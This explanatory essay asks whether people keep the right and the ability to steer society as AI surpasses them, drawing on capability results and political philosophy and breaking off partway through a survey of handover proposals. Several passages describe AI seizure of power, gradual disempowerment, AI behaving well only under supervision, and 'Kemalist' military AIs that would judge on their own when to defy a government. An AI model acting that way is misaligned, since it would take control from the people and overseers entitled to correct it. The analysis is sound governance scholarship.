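# Can people keep deciding humanity's future once AI knows and judges better than they do?

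## What steering means, and where AI already exceeds people

Political philosophers and AI governance researchers study whether people can keep directing their societies when AI systems know more and reason better than they do, and whether people should want to.

A mild version of this situation already exists. Mantic, a British startup that sells AI forecasts, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. These clients are free to ignore the forecasts, but an adviser who supplies them has some influence over the decision, and overruling the adviser becomes harder to justify as the forecasts improve.

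Much of the debate is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. No system of late 2026 fits that description. But according to TheWrap, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI could soon speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor.

### Three ways of knowing better

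The claim that an AI "knows better" can mean that it knows more facts, that it is better at judging how to achieve a goal, or that it is better at judging which goals are worth pursuing. People often confuse these three meanings, and much of the argument about AI and self-government depends on distinguishing them.

A country that must replace most of its power stations over the next 25 years might ask an AI system to draft its national energy plan. Some of the questions involved are about facts, such as how hard the wind blows off the northern coast in January. Others are about means, such as whether a subsidy for home batteries would let the country close its last gas plants by 2040. Answering these requires predicting what would happen if the government did something, and nobody can look that up. Still others are about ends, such as whether to flood an inhabited valley for a hydroelectric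 dam, or how much households should pay now for the benefit of people not yet born.

Skill in one of these helps with the others, up to a point. Better facts lead to better predictions about policy, and people often drop an aim once they learn what they would have to give up for it. But two ministers who agree on every forecast can still disagree about what should happen to the valley.

### The four parts of steering

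Steering here means setting goals, choosing among options, checking the results, and being able to reverse the choice.

Suppose parliament sets the ends of the energy plan by telling the system to find the cheapest way to bring emissions to zero by 2050 and keep the power on. The software also needs numbers that this instruction leaves out, such as how many hours of shortage a year are acceptable and how heavily a cost in 2045 weighs against the same cost today. Every choice favours some people over others. If parliament leaves these numbers open, the system or the engineer who configured it will choose them, and so set some of the plan's ends inside a model that few voters will ever look at.

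The system then compares many thousands of combinations of wind, solar, nuclear, storage and imports, and returns three. Parliament debates them and votes. The vote is a formality if one plan is good and the other two are obviously bad. It is a real choice if the three plans differ in ways that people care about, and if members can find out why the system discarded the rest.

Five years later, somebody has to check whether the plan is working. Anyone can see bills and blackouts, but telling bad luck from a bad plan is much harder because it requires estimating how another plan would have done. The best source of that estimate may be the system that wrote the plan. A useful check needs measurements independent of that system, and people or other systems that can interpret them.

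Last, parliament can repeal the plan whenever it wants to change course, but the effect of repeal depends on whether the gas plants are still standing, how long the supply contracts run, and whether the ministry still employs anyone who can plan a grid without the system.

A country can keep some of these and lose others. Its government might set the targets carefully but be offered only one plan for meeting them. Its auditors might report honestly on a failure that nobody can undo. A parliament with full power to reverse the plan but no independent check on it would never learn that it had a reason to use that power. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over what happens. This parliament would still have all its formal authority, but much of the real authority would have moved to the system without any change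 in the law.

An adviser's persuasiveness is a separate worry because it influences the people choosing a plan without changing how good the plan is.

### Legitimacy, and how people might lose control

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, and it is distinct from how good those decisions are. If an elected government adopts a wasteful energy plan after a fair debate and a proper vote, most people would say it had the right to do so, but a foreign engineering firm with a far better plan has no right to impose it. Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough gap in competence could ever give the firm that right.

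The ways people could lose control to AI differ considerably in their causes and in what might prevent them. In a seizure of power, AI systems take control against the will of the people who held it, and people may lose every part of steering at once. Many of the starkest warnings concern this case. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, said in autumn 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. The magazine calls such short timelines an outlier. Even among researchers who fear an AI takeover, the consensus is that the extreme risks are a few years away, and critics dispute many of the premises.

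In a handover, people voluntarily transfer governing decisions to an AI that they think serves human interests. In the best case, the AI would be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend or value. People openly disputed the idea in autumn 2026. Wang, for example, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Handover differs from successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity as the ruling species even at human expense, because the case for a handover rests on how it would benefit people.

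Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. It can happen without an attack or any decision to give up control. In the energy example, the grid operator automates its control room to save money. The regulator automates its audits because its staff can no longer keep up. The ministry stops training planners, and journalists ask an AI to summarise a plan that an AI wrote. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and nobody votes on whether people should stop running the grid. Better alignment would help against a seizure of power, but it might not help against gradual disempowerment, because systems that faithfully serve each separate customer could still collectively leave people without influence.

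### Mathematics

AI's superiority in knowing facts is easiest to establish in mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong no matter who produced it. The leading example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it stayed unproved for 167 years.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. A day later the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematics library, certified that the classical hypothesis was correctly stated and proved, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalised version. Independent mathematicians consider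 the AI-assisted proof almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited by The Free Press Journal. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize, and its president points out that the rules predate AI.

People checked this result without understanding it. The formal proof ran to about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it. Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics (International Business Times, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand (*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims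 Anthropic mathematician*, 2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*), which may make it easier to learn from.

The check worked because Lean tests each step mechanically, so nobody had to trust Claude. No program can check an energy plan this way to confirm that a subsidy will do what its designers expect.

### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which hundreds of entrants put probabilities on world events, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that it took him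 less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) put its professional forecasters ahead of every AI model and projected that they would stay ahead until mid-2027. The cup does not disprove that projection, because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Its questions also resolve within four months, while institutions often need forecasts that look years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly renewed set of questions.

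All of this mainly concerns facts about the near future. A ministry choosing an energy plan needs a different kind of forecast, one that compares what electricity would cost under each plan. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

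An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. Governments tend to ration power when supply is already failing, so a forecaster who expects high prices "if the government rations power" may be right even though rationing did not cause them. Judging a policy as a means to an end requires knowing what it would cause. The cup result is therefore weak evidence that AI would choose policies well, and somewhat better evidence that it can describe the conditions under which people will have to choose.

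### Long tasks and judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to skill with means, by testing whether a model can carry out a long piece of work towards a goal that somebody else has set. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time is the model's 50% time horizon. This measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

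By spring 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the best models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, included far longer tasks. According to figures from The Information, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and the length of work models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

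METR's tasks differ from those in an employee's ordinary week. Its original suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it compares the models with people new to the work, as a freelancer would be. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that time horizons on real research work are far shorter, and that the gap between benchmark and workplace is growing. Still, AI already does enough of the work of AI research that METR concluded development at Anthropic runs very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

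The models did worse on the tasks in the November update that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The likely reason is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so works best where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up.

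Working out what a person wants is one of the harder tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user meant it to do. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, it matters for steering, because a system can serve the goals people set only if it can tell what those goals are.

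None of these results measures judgement about ends. The philosophy task comes nearest, but a person can see that an argument for flooding the valley is strong and still not know whether to flood it. A proper test would need an answer key, and whoever wrote it would first have to settle what is worth pursuing, which is the matter in dispute. AI systems may turn out to judge ends well, for example by noticing contradictions in what people say they want or consequences that everyone else had missed. For now, no test score can show whether they judge ends better than people do.

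## Philosophical argument: why knowing better does not confer the right to decide

Even if a test could show that an AI system is better than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing, that would not settle whether the system should decide for everyone. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this question, whether the wise should rule, for some 2,400 years.

### The ship and its passengers

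In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a badly run ship. The captain is taller and stronger than his crew but a little deaf, poor of sight and not much of a navigator (*The Complete Plato*). The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They drug the captain, seize the ship, help themselves to the stores, and praise anyone who helps them as an able seaman. The true pilot has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, but the sailors would call him "a star-gazer, an idle babbler, a useless fellow" (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*). Readers usually take the captain to stand for the people, the sailors for politicians and the pilot for the philosopher.

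The comparison is persuasive because nobody thinks a crew should vote on which way is north. The American political theorist Michael Walzer answered it in his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice* by arguing that the navigator knows how to reach the port that the passengers choose. *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy* (Gilley, 2016) quotes him as saying that the navigator's skill "is simply irrelevant to the decision that the passengers have to make". On this view, an AI might find the cheapest way to bring a country's emissions to zero, but if the plan involved flooding an inhabited valley, the country would still have to decide whether to do it.

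In practice it can be hard to separate questions about means from questions about ends. Gilley's example is Singapore, whose prime minister Lee Kuan Yew refused a casino in 1970 because he thought it would corrupt the city's morals. When his son's government revived the idea in 2004, 52 per cent of respondents at a public forum opposed casinos, and another 30 per cent opposed them unless there were strong safeguards. The government answered that this was "a policy matter" that did not call for a referendum, and went ahead. Gilley's rough arithmetic supports the decision. For the casinos to do more harm than good, each of about 27,000 problem gamblers would have to cost society some $55,000 a year, and estimates for a comparable economy run from about $1,000 to $10,000. But someone who shares Lee's worry about morals can accept these figures and still oppose the casinos. By calling the casinos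 a policy matter, the government had already settled who would decide. An AI that drafts plans for a ministry would make the same kind of classification many times a day, and probably nobody would notice most of them.

Plato could also reply that his philosopher knows what is good, and so knows the best port as well as the way there. Walzer (1981) had already addressed this stronger claim in *Philosophy and Democracy*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that political questions have right answers and that a philosopher might find them. But he argues that the people's claim to rule rests on who they are, not on what they know. They are the ones who must obey the law, and he follows Rousseau in holding that a law can bind people as free men and women only if they make it. So they have a right to decide wrongly, at least about their own affairs.

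Walzer imagines two buttons on his desk, one that would enact policy A and one that would enact policy B. He is convinced that A is right, but as a citizen he must wait for the people to choose. If they choose B, then B is what ought to happen. He can keep arguing for A in the meantime.

An AI system connected to a government's computers would have something very like those buttons. Walzer's argument applies to it unchanged, because he never assumed that the philosopher was mistaken. But he says he will not defend Rousseau's premise, only work out what follows from it. Anyone who thinks that laws bind people because the laws are good will need another reason to stop the AI from pressing the buttons.

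### Dahl's guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl set out the case for guardianship, or rule by the best, in full in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), partly as a dialogue between a democrat and a defender of guardianship. The defender points out that we let surgeons operate without taking a vote, and that we do not let children run their own lives. The defender then argues that governing a country is harder than surgery, because it requires an understanding of what is good for people, the virtue to pursue it, and a great deal of technical knowledge, and few people have all three. On this view, it would be odd to require expertise for removing an appendix but not for making decisions about war.

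Dahl replied that a patient who trusts a surgeon can still refuse the operation or find another surgeon, whereas people ruled by guardians give up that choice. Most policies also trade one good against another under uncertainty, which technical training does not teach anyone to do. Power also tends to corrupt rulers who start out virtuous. According to Rost's summary of Dahl in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the demands on guardians are practically impossible to satisfy, and no identifiable group has ever shown it could satisfy them.

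Much of this depends on what human beings happen to be like. As Rost points out, a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought nobody could have. Its virtue would be harder to establish, because virtue in an AI would amount to something like alignment, and good behaviour under supervision is imperfect evidence of how an AI would behave once it held power. Even an AI with no ambitions of its own could serve those of the company that trained it. Dahl's point about the surgeon holds however competent the guardian becomes, because it concerns whether people can withdraw their trust.

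### Estlund: "what makes you boss?"

One way to resist rule by the wise is to deny that anyone is wise about politics. Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* notes that this makes it hard to understand why we criticise politicians or prefer one candidate to another. Another way is to say that the many know more than the few, as Hélène Landemore does when she argues that diverse groups can outperform individual experts. The philosopher David Estlund takes neither route. His argument runs roughly as follows:

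1. Some answers to political questions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them.
2. It does not follow that those people have authority over the rest. Estlund calls the mistake of thinking so the "expert/boss fallacy".
3. A justification for coercing people must be acceptable to all qualified points of view.
4. Qualified people can disagree about who the wise are, so nobody can justify coercing others on the ground of being wiser.

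In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund asks an expert who claims the right to rule, "what makes you boss?" He compares the expert's position with a religious one. A religion might be true and have clear implications for the law, but people who do not accept it could still object to being ruled by it. Estlund (2009) deliberately chose the vague word "qualified" as a blander and emptier substitute for John Rawls's "reasonable", and a good deal depends on which views it excludes.

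The fourth step is easiest to see in Estlund's debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published in Cato Unbound as *expert/boss fallacy* (2006). They debated whether to give more political power to college graduates or economists. Estlund said that some citizens could reasonably doubt the benefits of the extra education, given the history of such matters, and that their doubt, even if mistaken, was enough to defeat the justification for giving graduates more power. He did not say that graduates would govern badly.

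Suppose that an AI system has published its predictions about policy for twenty years, that independent bodies have scored them, and that it has beaten every human institution by a wide margin. It also belongs to no social class whose privileges it might protect. The doubts that apply to graduates would lose much of their force. A citizen who denied that the system predicted better would be rejecting the scored record, which could hardly count as a qualified point of view. Estlund says that knowing better cannot justify coercion partly because others might not accept that you know better. If everyone did accept it, that part of the objection would no longer apply. The second step would survive, but by itself it shows only that getting from "this system knows best" to "this system should rule" takes a further premise, and it leaves open whether there is one that would work.

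I think the objection holds up better on questions about ends.

No test can show whether the valley was worth more than the electricity. Qualified people can disagree with the machine about that and about whether it is the better judge, and they might reasonably suspect the company that built it. Demonstrable superiority would make it unreasonable to ignore the system's predictions, but would not by itself make it unreasonable to reject its goals.

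Rost argues that theories of legitimate government implicitly assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. People can hardly accept a justification that they cannot follow. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand. Better engineering might fix opacity, but he expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot.

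The Riemann proof complicates this, because mathematicians accepted it because it passed a mechanical check, not because they understood it. Perhaps citizens could likewise accept a decision they did not understand if they had a reliable check. But a proof checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, and people disagree about what would count as correct for the valley.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of epistocracy. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is itself a form of epistocracy that escapes the usual objections. Voters can put knowledgeable people in charge without accepting that knowledge entitles anyone to office. A parliament might similarly appoint an AI for a fixed term and keep the power to dismiss it. The AI's authority would then come from the appointment, and would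 last only as long as parliament could actually revoke it.

### Equality among citizens

Giving graduates extra votes ranks some citizens above others. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, Estlund says that in a democracy the majority on any decision rules over the minority, but that the "invidious comparisons" behind epistocracy add something beyond that. An AI ruler might avoid ranking citizens against each other, because it would stand above all of them.

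The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) bases democratic authority on public equality. Institutions must treat people as equals, and in ways that people can recognise as equal treatment. An AI might treat people as equals better than any parliament has, by giving everyone's interests exactly the same weight, but making that equality recognisable is harder. Suppose the system decides that slightly lower bills for a million households outweigh a farmer's home in the valley. Rost observes that people in the farmer's position may be unable to tell whether they are being treated as equals, even if they are. An election is a much cruder way of treating people equally, but anyone can check that it does so by counting the votes.

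Independent auditors might narrow this gap if the farmer had good reason to trust them. But auditors could do little about the engineers, who chose the system's weights and so had more say over them than the farmer did.

In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović rejects the link between equality and voting. He wants AI to help replace democracy with something better, probably a mixed constitution in which voters decide some matters and qualified bodies decide others. He points out that children and foreigners cannot vote in a country's elections, yet nobody concludes that their lives matter less. He adds that nobody proposes a referendum on whether to approve a drug. In his view, government should aim to serve the people, whether or not they do the governing.

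He is right that equal worth does not by itself require equal power. But children get the vote when they grow up, and a legislature can change its drug regulator's mandate. Permanently excluding all adults from a decision would be different, because they could neither outgrow the exclusion nor reverse it. Arandjelović also says that science cannot settle how much safety to give up for cheaper building materials, and he thinks such questions take years of philosophical training. That training may well help people reason about the trade-off, but the residents could still ask the philosophers Estlund's question.

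### Brennan: the right not to be ruled by the incompetent

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan asks instead whether incompetent people have a right to decide for others. If a jury sleeps through the evidence, or cannot follow it, and convicts anyway, the defendant has a complaint even if the court selected the jurors properly, because they used great power over someone else without the competence to use it. Brennan thinks voters are often in the same position. An election imposes a government on everyone, including people who voted against it, and a single vote so rarely changes the result that most voters have little reason to study the issues. In his view, people who must live with the outcome have a claim to a competent electorate, as the defendant has to a competent jury.

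This gives Brennan a reply to Estlund, which the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes. The expert/boss fallacy is treating expertise as "sufficient reason for one person to hold power over others". Brennan does not need to claim that, because his argument is that incompetence is a reason for someone not to hold power. According to the post, he concludes that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

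Whether Brennan's argument supports AI rule depends on what competence means. If it means meeting a certain standard, a juror who understands the evidence does not become unfit because a machine would understand it better. But if competence means being as good as the best available decision-maker, no human would qualify once a superintelligence existed, including Brennan's informed voters. Rost describes AI rule as the epistocratic argument carried to its logical extreme, but that extension needs a further argument. Brennan would take power from uninformed voters and leave it with informed ones, who already had it. If no human qualified, giving power to the machine would still need a justification, and "because it knows best" is the inference Brennan was trying to avoid.

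Brennan could instead argue that we should use whichever system governs best. This position is consistent and probably the most direct argument for AI rule, but it requires a way to tell which system governs best. The AI that outperforms voters might also be used to inform them, and if it made them competent, his complaint about the jury would no longer apply.

### Raz: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that knowing better can sometimes give someone authority over others. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. A hiker lost in fog wants to get down the mountain alive. If she is more likely to manage it by obeying a guide than by following her own judgement, the guide's orders can bind her. They also replace her own guesses,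 because if she obeyed only when she agreed, she would lose most of the benefit of having a guide.

*The Service Conception* sets out the two conditions for legitimate authority that matter most here. The "normal justification thesis" requires that a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she tried to follow the authority than if she didn't. The "independence condition" requires that, on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.

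The normal justification thesis does not require the guide to be human or elected. An AI that was better than a grid operator at preventing blackouts could have authority over how the operator ran the grid. Under the thesis, authority also varies by person and subject, so a pharmacologist may owe a drug regulator less obedience than her neighbours do. This keeps power divided among human authorities, because nobody is best at everything. But a superintelligence would be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, so the thesis would justify something close to general rule. The independence condition would then be the main limit on its authority.

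That condition clearly protects some private choices. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have a better one assigned to them. It is less clear what the condition protects in politics. A country might reasonably think it more important to decide for itself whether to flood the valley than to get the answer right, but it would be strange to think that about the safe voltage of a transformer. Decisions such as how to ration electricity during a shortage fall in between, because a mistake could kill people, but choosing whom to cut off first also means choosing whose needs matter. Raz's condition requires weighing the value of deciding against the value of being right, but it does not specify the weights. It probably rules out handing everything to an AI, but it would allow a great deal of government by machine, and more as the stakes rose.

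Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's service conception cannot convincingly explain the authority of democracy either. A defender of Raz might accept this and say that elected governments have to earn their authority as any other authority does. On that view, people could not object to AI rule merely because nobody had voted for it.

### When nobody can check the guide

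The hiker can judge her guide by whether she gets home. Rost thinks the service conception requires that people can assess an authority's record in some such way, and that a large enough gap in ability would prevent this. A superintelligent government would change the conditions under which people judged it, so they would struggle to estimate how things would have gone otherwise. It could also foresee and shape the measures they would use. Central banks pose a mild version of this problem because they alter the economy they are judged on, but legislators with their own economists can still tell whether inflation is on target.

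People who care only about results face this difficulty too. They need a measure of good government, and Rost argues that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether a given measure captures what people value. They would then have to ask the AI whether the measure used to evaluate it was fair.

Rost applies six criteria, including legitimacy, accountability and whether people can correct the system, to an imagined superintelligence with a limited constitutional mandate. Even assuming that it at least tries to carry out that mandate, he finds that it fails four of the six for reasons inherent in the arrangement. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the lack of any backup if a single system goes wrong and the tendency of its mandate to grow. Legislatures that saw it succeed in one field would give it another, and each step would be properly authorised. Rost thinks the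 other two failures need new political theory. One is the problem of justifying decisions that people cannot understand. The other is that people would not be free in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, which requires that no one be able to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, whether or not anyone does. By that definition, even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions.

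These failures also tend to occur together. A central bank may be secretive but still answer to a committee that can replace its leaders, so one safeguard makes up for the lack of another. But if overseers cannot judge an AI's performance at all, publishing its reasoning, questioning it and threatening to replace it all become less useful.

Rost anticipates the objection that taking his criteria from democratic theory biases the test. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria. This shows that the criteria can be used to distinguish between institutions, but it would not persuade someone who thinks only good outcomes matter. His conclusion also depends on the gap between AI and people being extreme. He suggests confining AI authority to areas where people can assess outcomes, and Raz's test might be usable there after all.

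### Believing an adviser and obeying it

Much of the pressure to obey a superior AI comes from confusing authority over belief with authority over action. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas define practical authority as the second kind. A weather forecaster has authority over what I should believe about tomorrow's rain, but not over whether I hold the picnic.

Even when deciding what to believe, people need not defer completely to a more reliable AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that they should replace their own reasons with the AI's verdict, since mixing in their own opinion may only make them less accurate. Lange objects that users may wrongly assume the system has already considered everything they know, and that a doctor who stops reasoning about a diagnosis is left with a conclusion they don't understand. He proposes that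 people should normally defer to a reliable system but treat its output as one reason among others. They should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable source disagrees, or when they know something that the system plausibly missed.

A minister could follow Lange's advice, believe every estimate in the energy plan and still reject the plan without contradicting herself. But if the system also tells her that flooding the valley is the right thing to do, all things considered, and she believes it, refusing looks perverse. For a private decision, it may well be. But a minister acts for other people, and as Walzer's buttons show, she can be certain that A is right and still lack the right to impose it. She should take the AI's case to parliament and argue for it.

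The distinction is only useful if the people being advised can still say no. Rost cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, if they were warned about its limits. In his reading, the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. He thinks this works when the gap in ability is modest, because judges can form their own view. It is much less certain to work with an adviser that its users could never catch in a mistake.

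### Can a machine have a vision for society?

Some writers also claim that machines are unable to choose a society's goals, which is a separate issue from who has the right to choose them.

Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* draws a version of this contrast between human officials and political leaders. For Weber, an official's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously even when he thinks it wrong, while a leader's lies in taking personal responsibility for what he does, which he cannot pass to anyone else. By this standard, an obedient AI would make an excellent official, but it is harder to see how it could be a leader. Voters can remove a politician from office and historians can disgrace him, and he has reason to care about both. Rost notes that replacing the leadership, one of the main ways to hold a central bank to account, has no real equivalent when the agent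 is not a person. Engineers could switch an AI off, but that would be a sanction only if the AI had something to lose. Greater intelligence would not change this, though better evidence about whether AI systems have interests of their own might.

John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, writes in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* that AI is good at recognising patterns but cannot decide "which questions are worth asking" or what kind of future people should build. His examples include how to balance surveillance against civil liberty and what justice requires of a very unequal society. He says these questions have no single solution, so they need human judgement and a sense of context that only people in communities can have.

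This may not remain accurate as a description of what AI can produce. Today's chatbots will readily propose national goals and argue for them. METR's finding that none of the new evaluations its models designed were useful supports Palfrey better, because it suggests that models are still poor at working out what is worth investigating. But that describes systems in 2026, and developers are trying to change it. The lack of a single solution also doesn't set people apart from machines. If there is no correct balance between surveillance and liberty, people cannot discover it either, though they can settle on a balance and live under it.

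*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a stronger reason to think that some of the limit is permanent. It argues that there is no collective will apart from some procedure for forming it, because people's preferences depend on how someone asks about them and change as people hear one another's reasons. Revel and Pénigaud therefore reject the premise of Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, that the will of the people is already there for a good enough machine to read. In the story, a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who should run the country. Polls and AI summaries can offer reasonable pictures of what people want, which may help them understand each other. The paper compares these pictures to a compass and warns against using them to make binding decisions.

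Even if a future AI could predict how the whole procedure would come out, including every speech and change of mind, its prediction would not be the people's decision, just as correctly predicting that two people will marry does not make them married. Until people decide, they have committed themselves to nothing and can still depart from the forecast. This limit on what prediction can do applies however capable the AI is, because it follows from what it means for a choice to be the people's own. The limit is narrow, since it does not ensure that people will choose well or prevent them from choosing to let a machine decide.

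Walzer would put a condition on that last choice, since he suggests that even a sovereign people cannot renounce its future right to decide. By that standard, a parliament could let an AI set this year's energy plan only if the next parliament kept the right to take the decision back.

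## Philosophical argument: whether people should hand decisions to a trustworthy AI

Walzer and Estlund were answering experts who claim a right to rule. In a handover, nobody has to claim that right, because people give the power away believing they will be better off. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He calls successionism very bad and exactly what AI safety opposes, but he finds it plausible that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve people well.

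### The state as a service provider

Alexander thinks handing the state's decisions to a trustworthy AI sounds wrong largely because of a nationalist picture of the state, in which the state expresses the life of a people and should be led by one of them. On the liberal picture, the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals by providing public order, coordination and redistribution. If machines can provide these better, he sees no more reason to keep humans governing than to keep them collecting rubbish.

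The comparison suits some of what governments do, such as issuing passports. But households notice when nobody has emptied their bins, and the town can hire another contractor. A government also decides which services to provide and who pays for them, so automating it means automating some choices about ends. Alexander could answer that these ends should come from the citizens anyway, and that a good enough AI would learn what they are. He describes five possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest, which differ greatly in how much control they leave to people.

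### Five visions of a handover

The weakest version, which Alexander calls "Kemalist AI", is meant to prevent coups. An elected leader today cannot easily become a tyrant, because he needs workers and soldiers to go along with him. If AI replaces both, a small group could seize power and perhaps keep it forever. Alexander thinks dividing the command would not help much, because the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could conspire. Requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every military order with their own cryptographic keys might work, but he doubts that anyone will do it. So he proposes military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person.

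Citizens would still set goals, choose among policies, check the results and repeal laws, but they would no longer have final control over the use of force. The name refers to Turkey, whose army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Soldiers who defend democracy have to judge when a government has stopped being democratic. AI soldiers would have to make the same judgement, perhaps after a disputed election in which both sides claimed to be the democratic one.

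In "President Claude", Alexander imagines that Americans have amended their constitution to let an AI run for president, and that a perfectly aligned Claude 10 is running against four human politicians in 2028. Claude is smarter than they are, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, and holds policy views closer to the reader's own. Alexander asks why anyone who cares about competence and character would vote against it.

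In principle, electing an AI president keeps all four parts of steering, because Congress and the courts can check a president and voters can elect a human next time. But Alexander argues for the idea by imagining campaigns that psychopaths win with AI-made propaganda. Voters fooled by such propaganda could not reliably pick out an honest machine either, or judge four years later whether to keep it.

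The third vision, "Parliament of Angels", gives every citizen an AI representative. A citizen trains hers by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire or naming a pundit she mostly agrees with. The AI votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate with everyone else's AIs, and she can overrule it on any issue. Alexander wants an alternative both to elected representatives, who may be corrupt, and to direct votes by citizens, who rarely have time to study a complicated law. In California, he says, interest groups propose ballot measures with appealing titles and hide large payments to themselves near the end of the text.

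This would give citizens more say over which goals to pursue than they have now, but they would find it hard to check their AIs' decisions. If a citizen's AI gave up a bus route to win a hospital, she could not easily tell whether the trade was a good one, and overruling the AI on the bus route might lose her the hospital. The AI representatives might also be less varied than the people they represented. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) complains that he now hears Claude's voice in conference slides, videos and emails from people who once had their own. If one company's model cast most of the votes, the parliament would share that model's blind spots.

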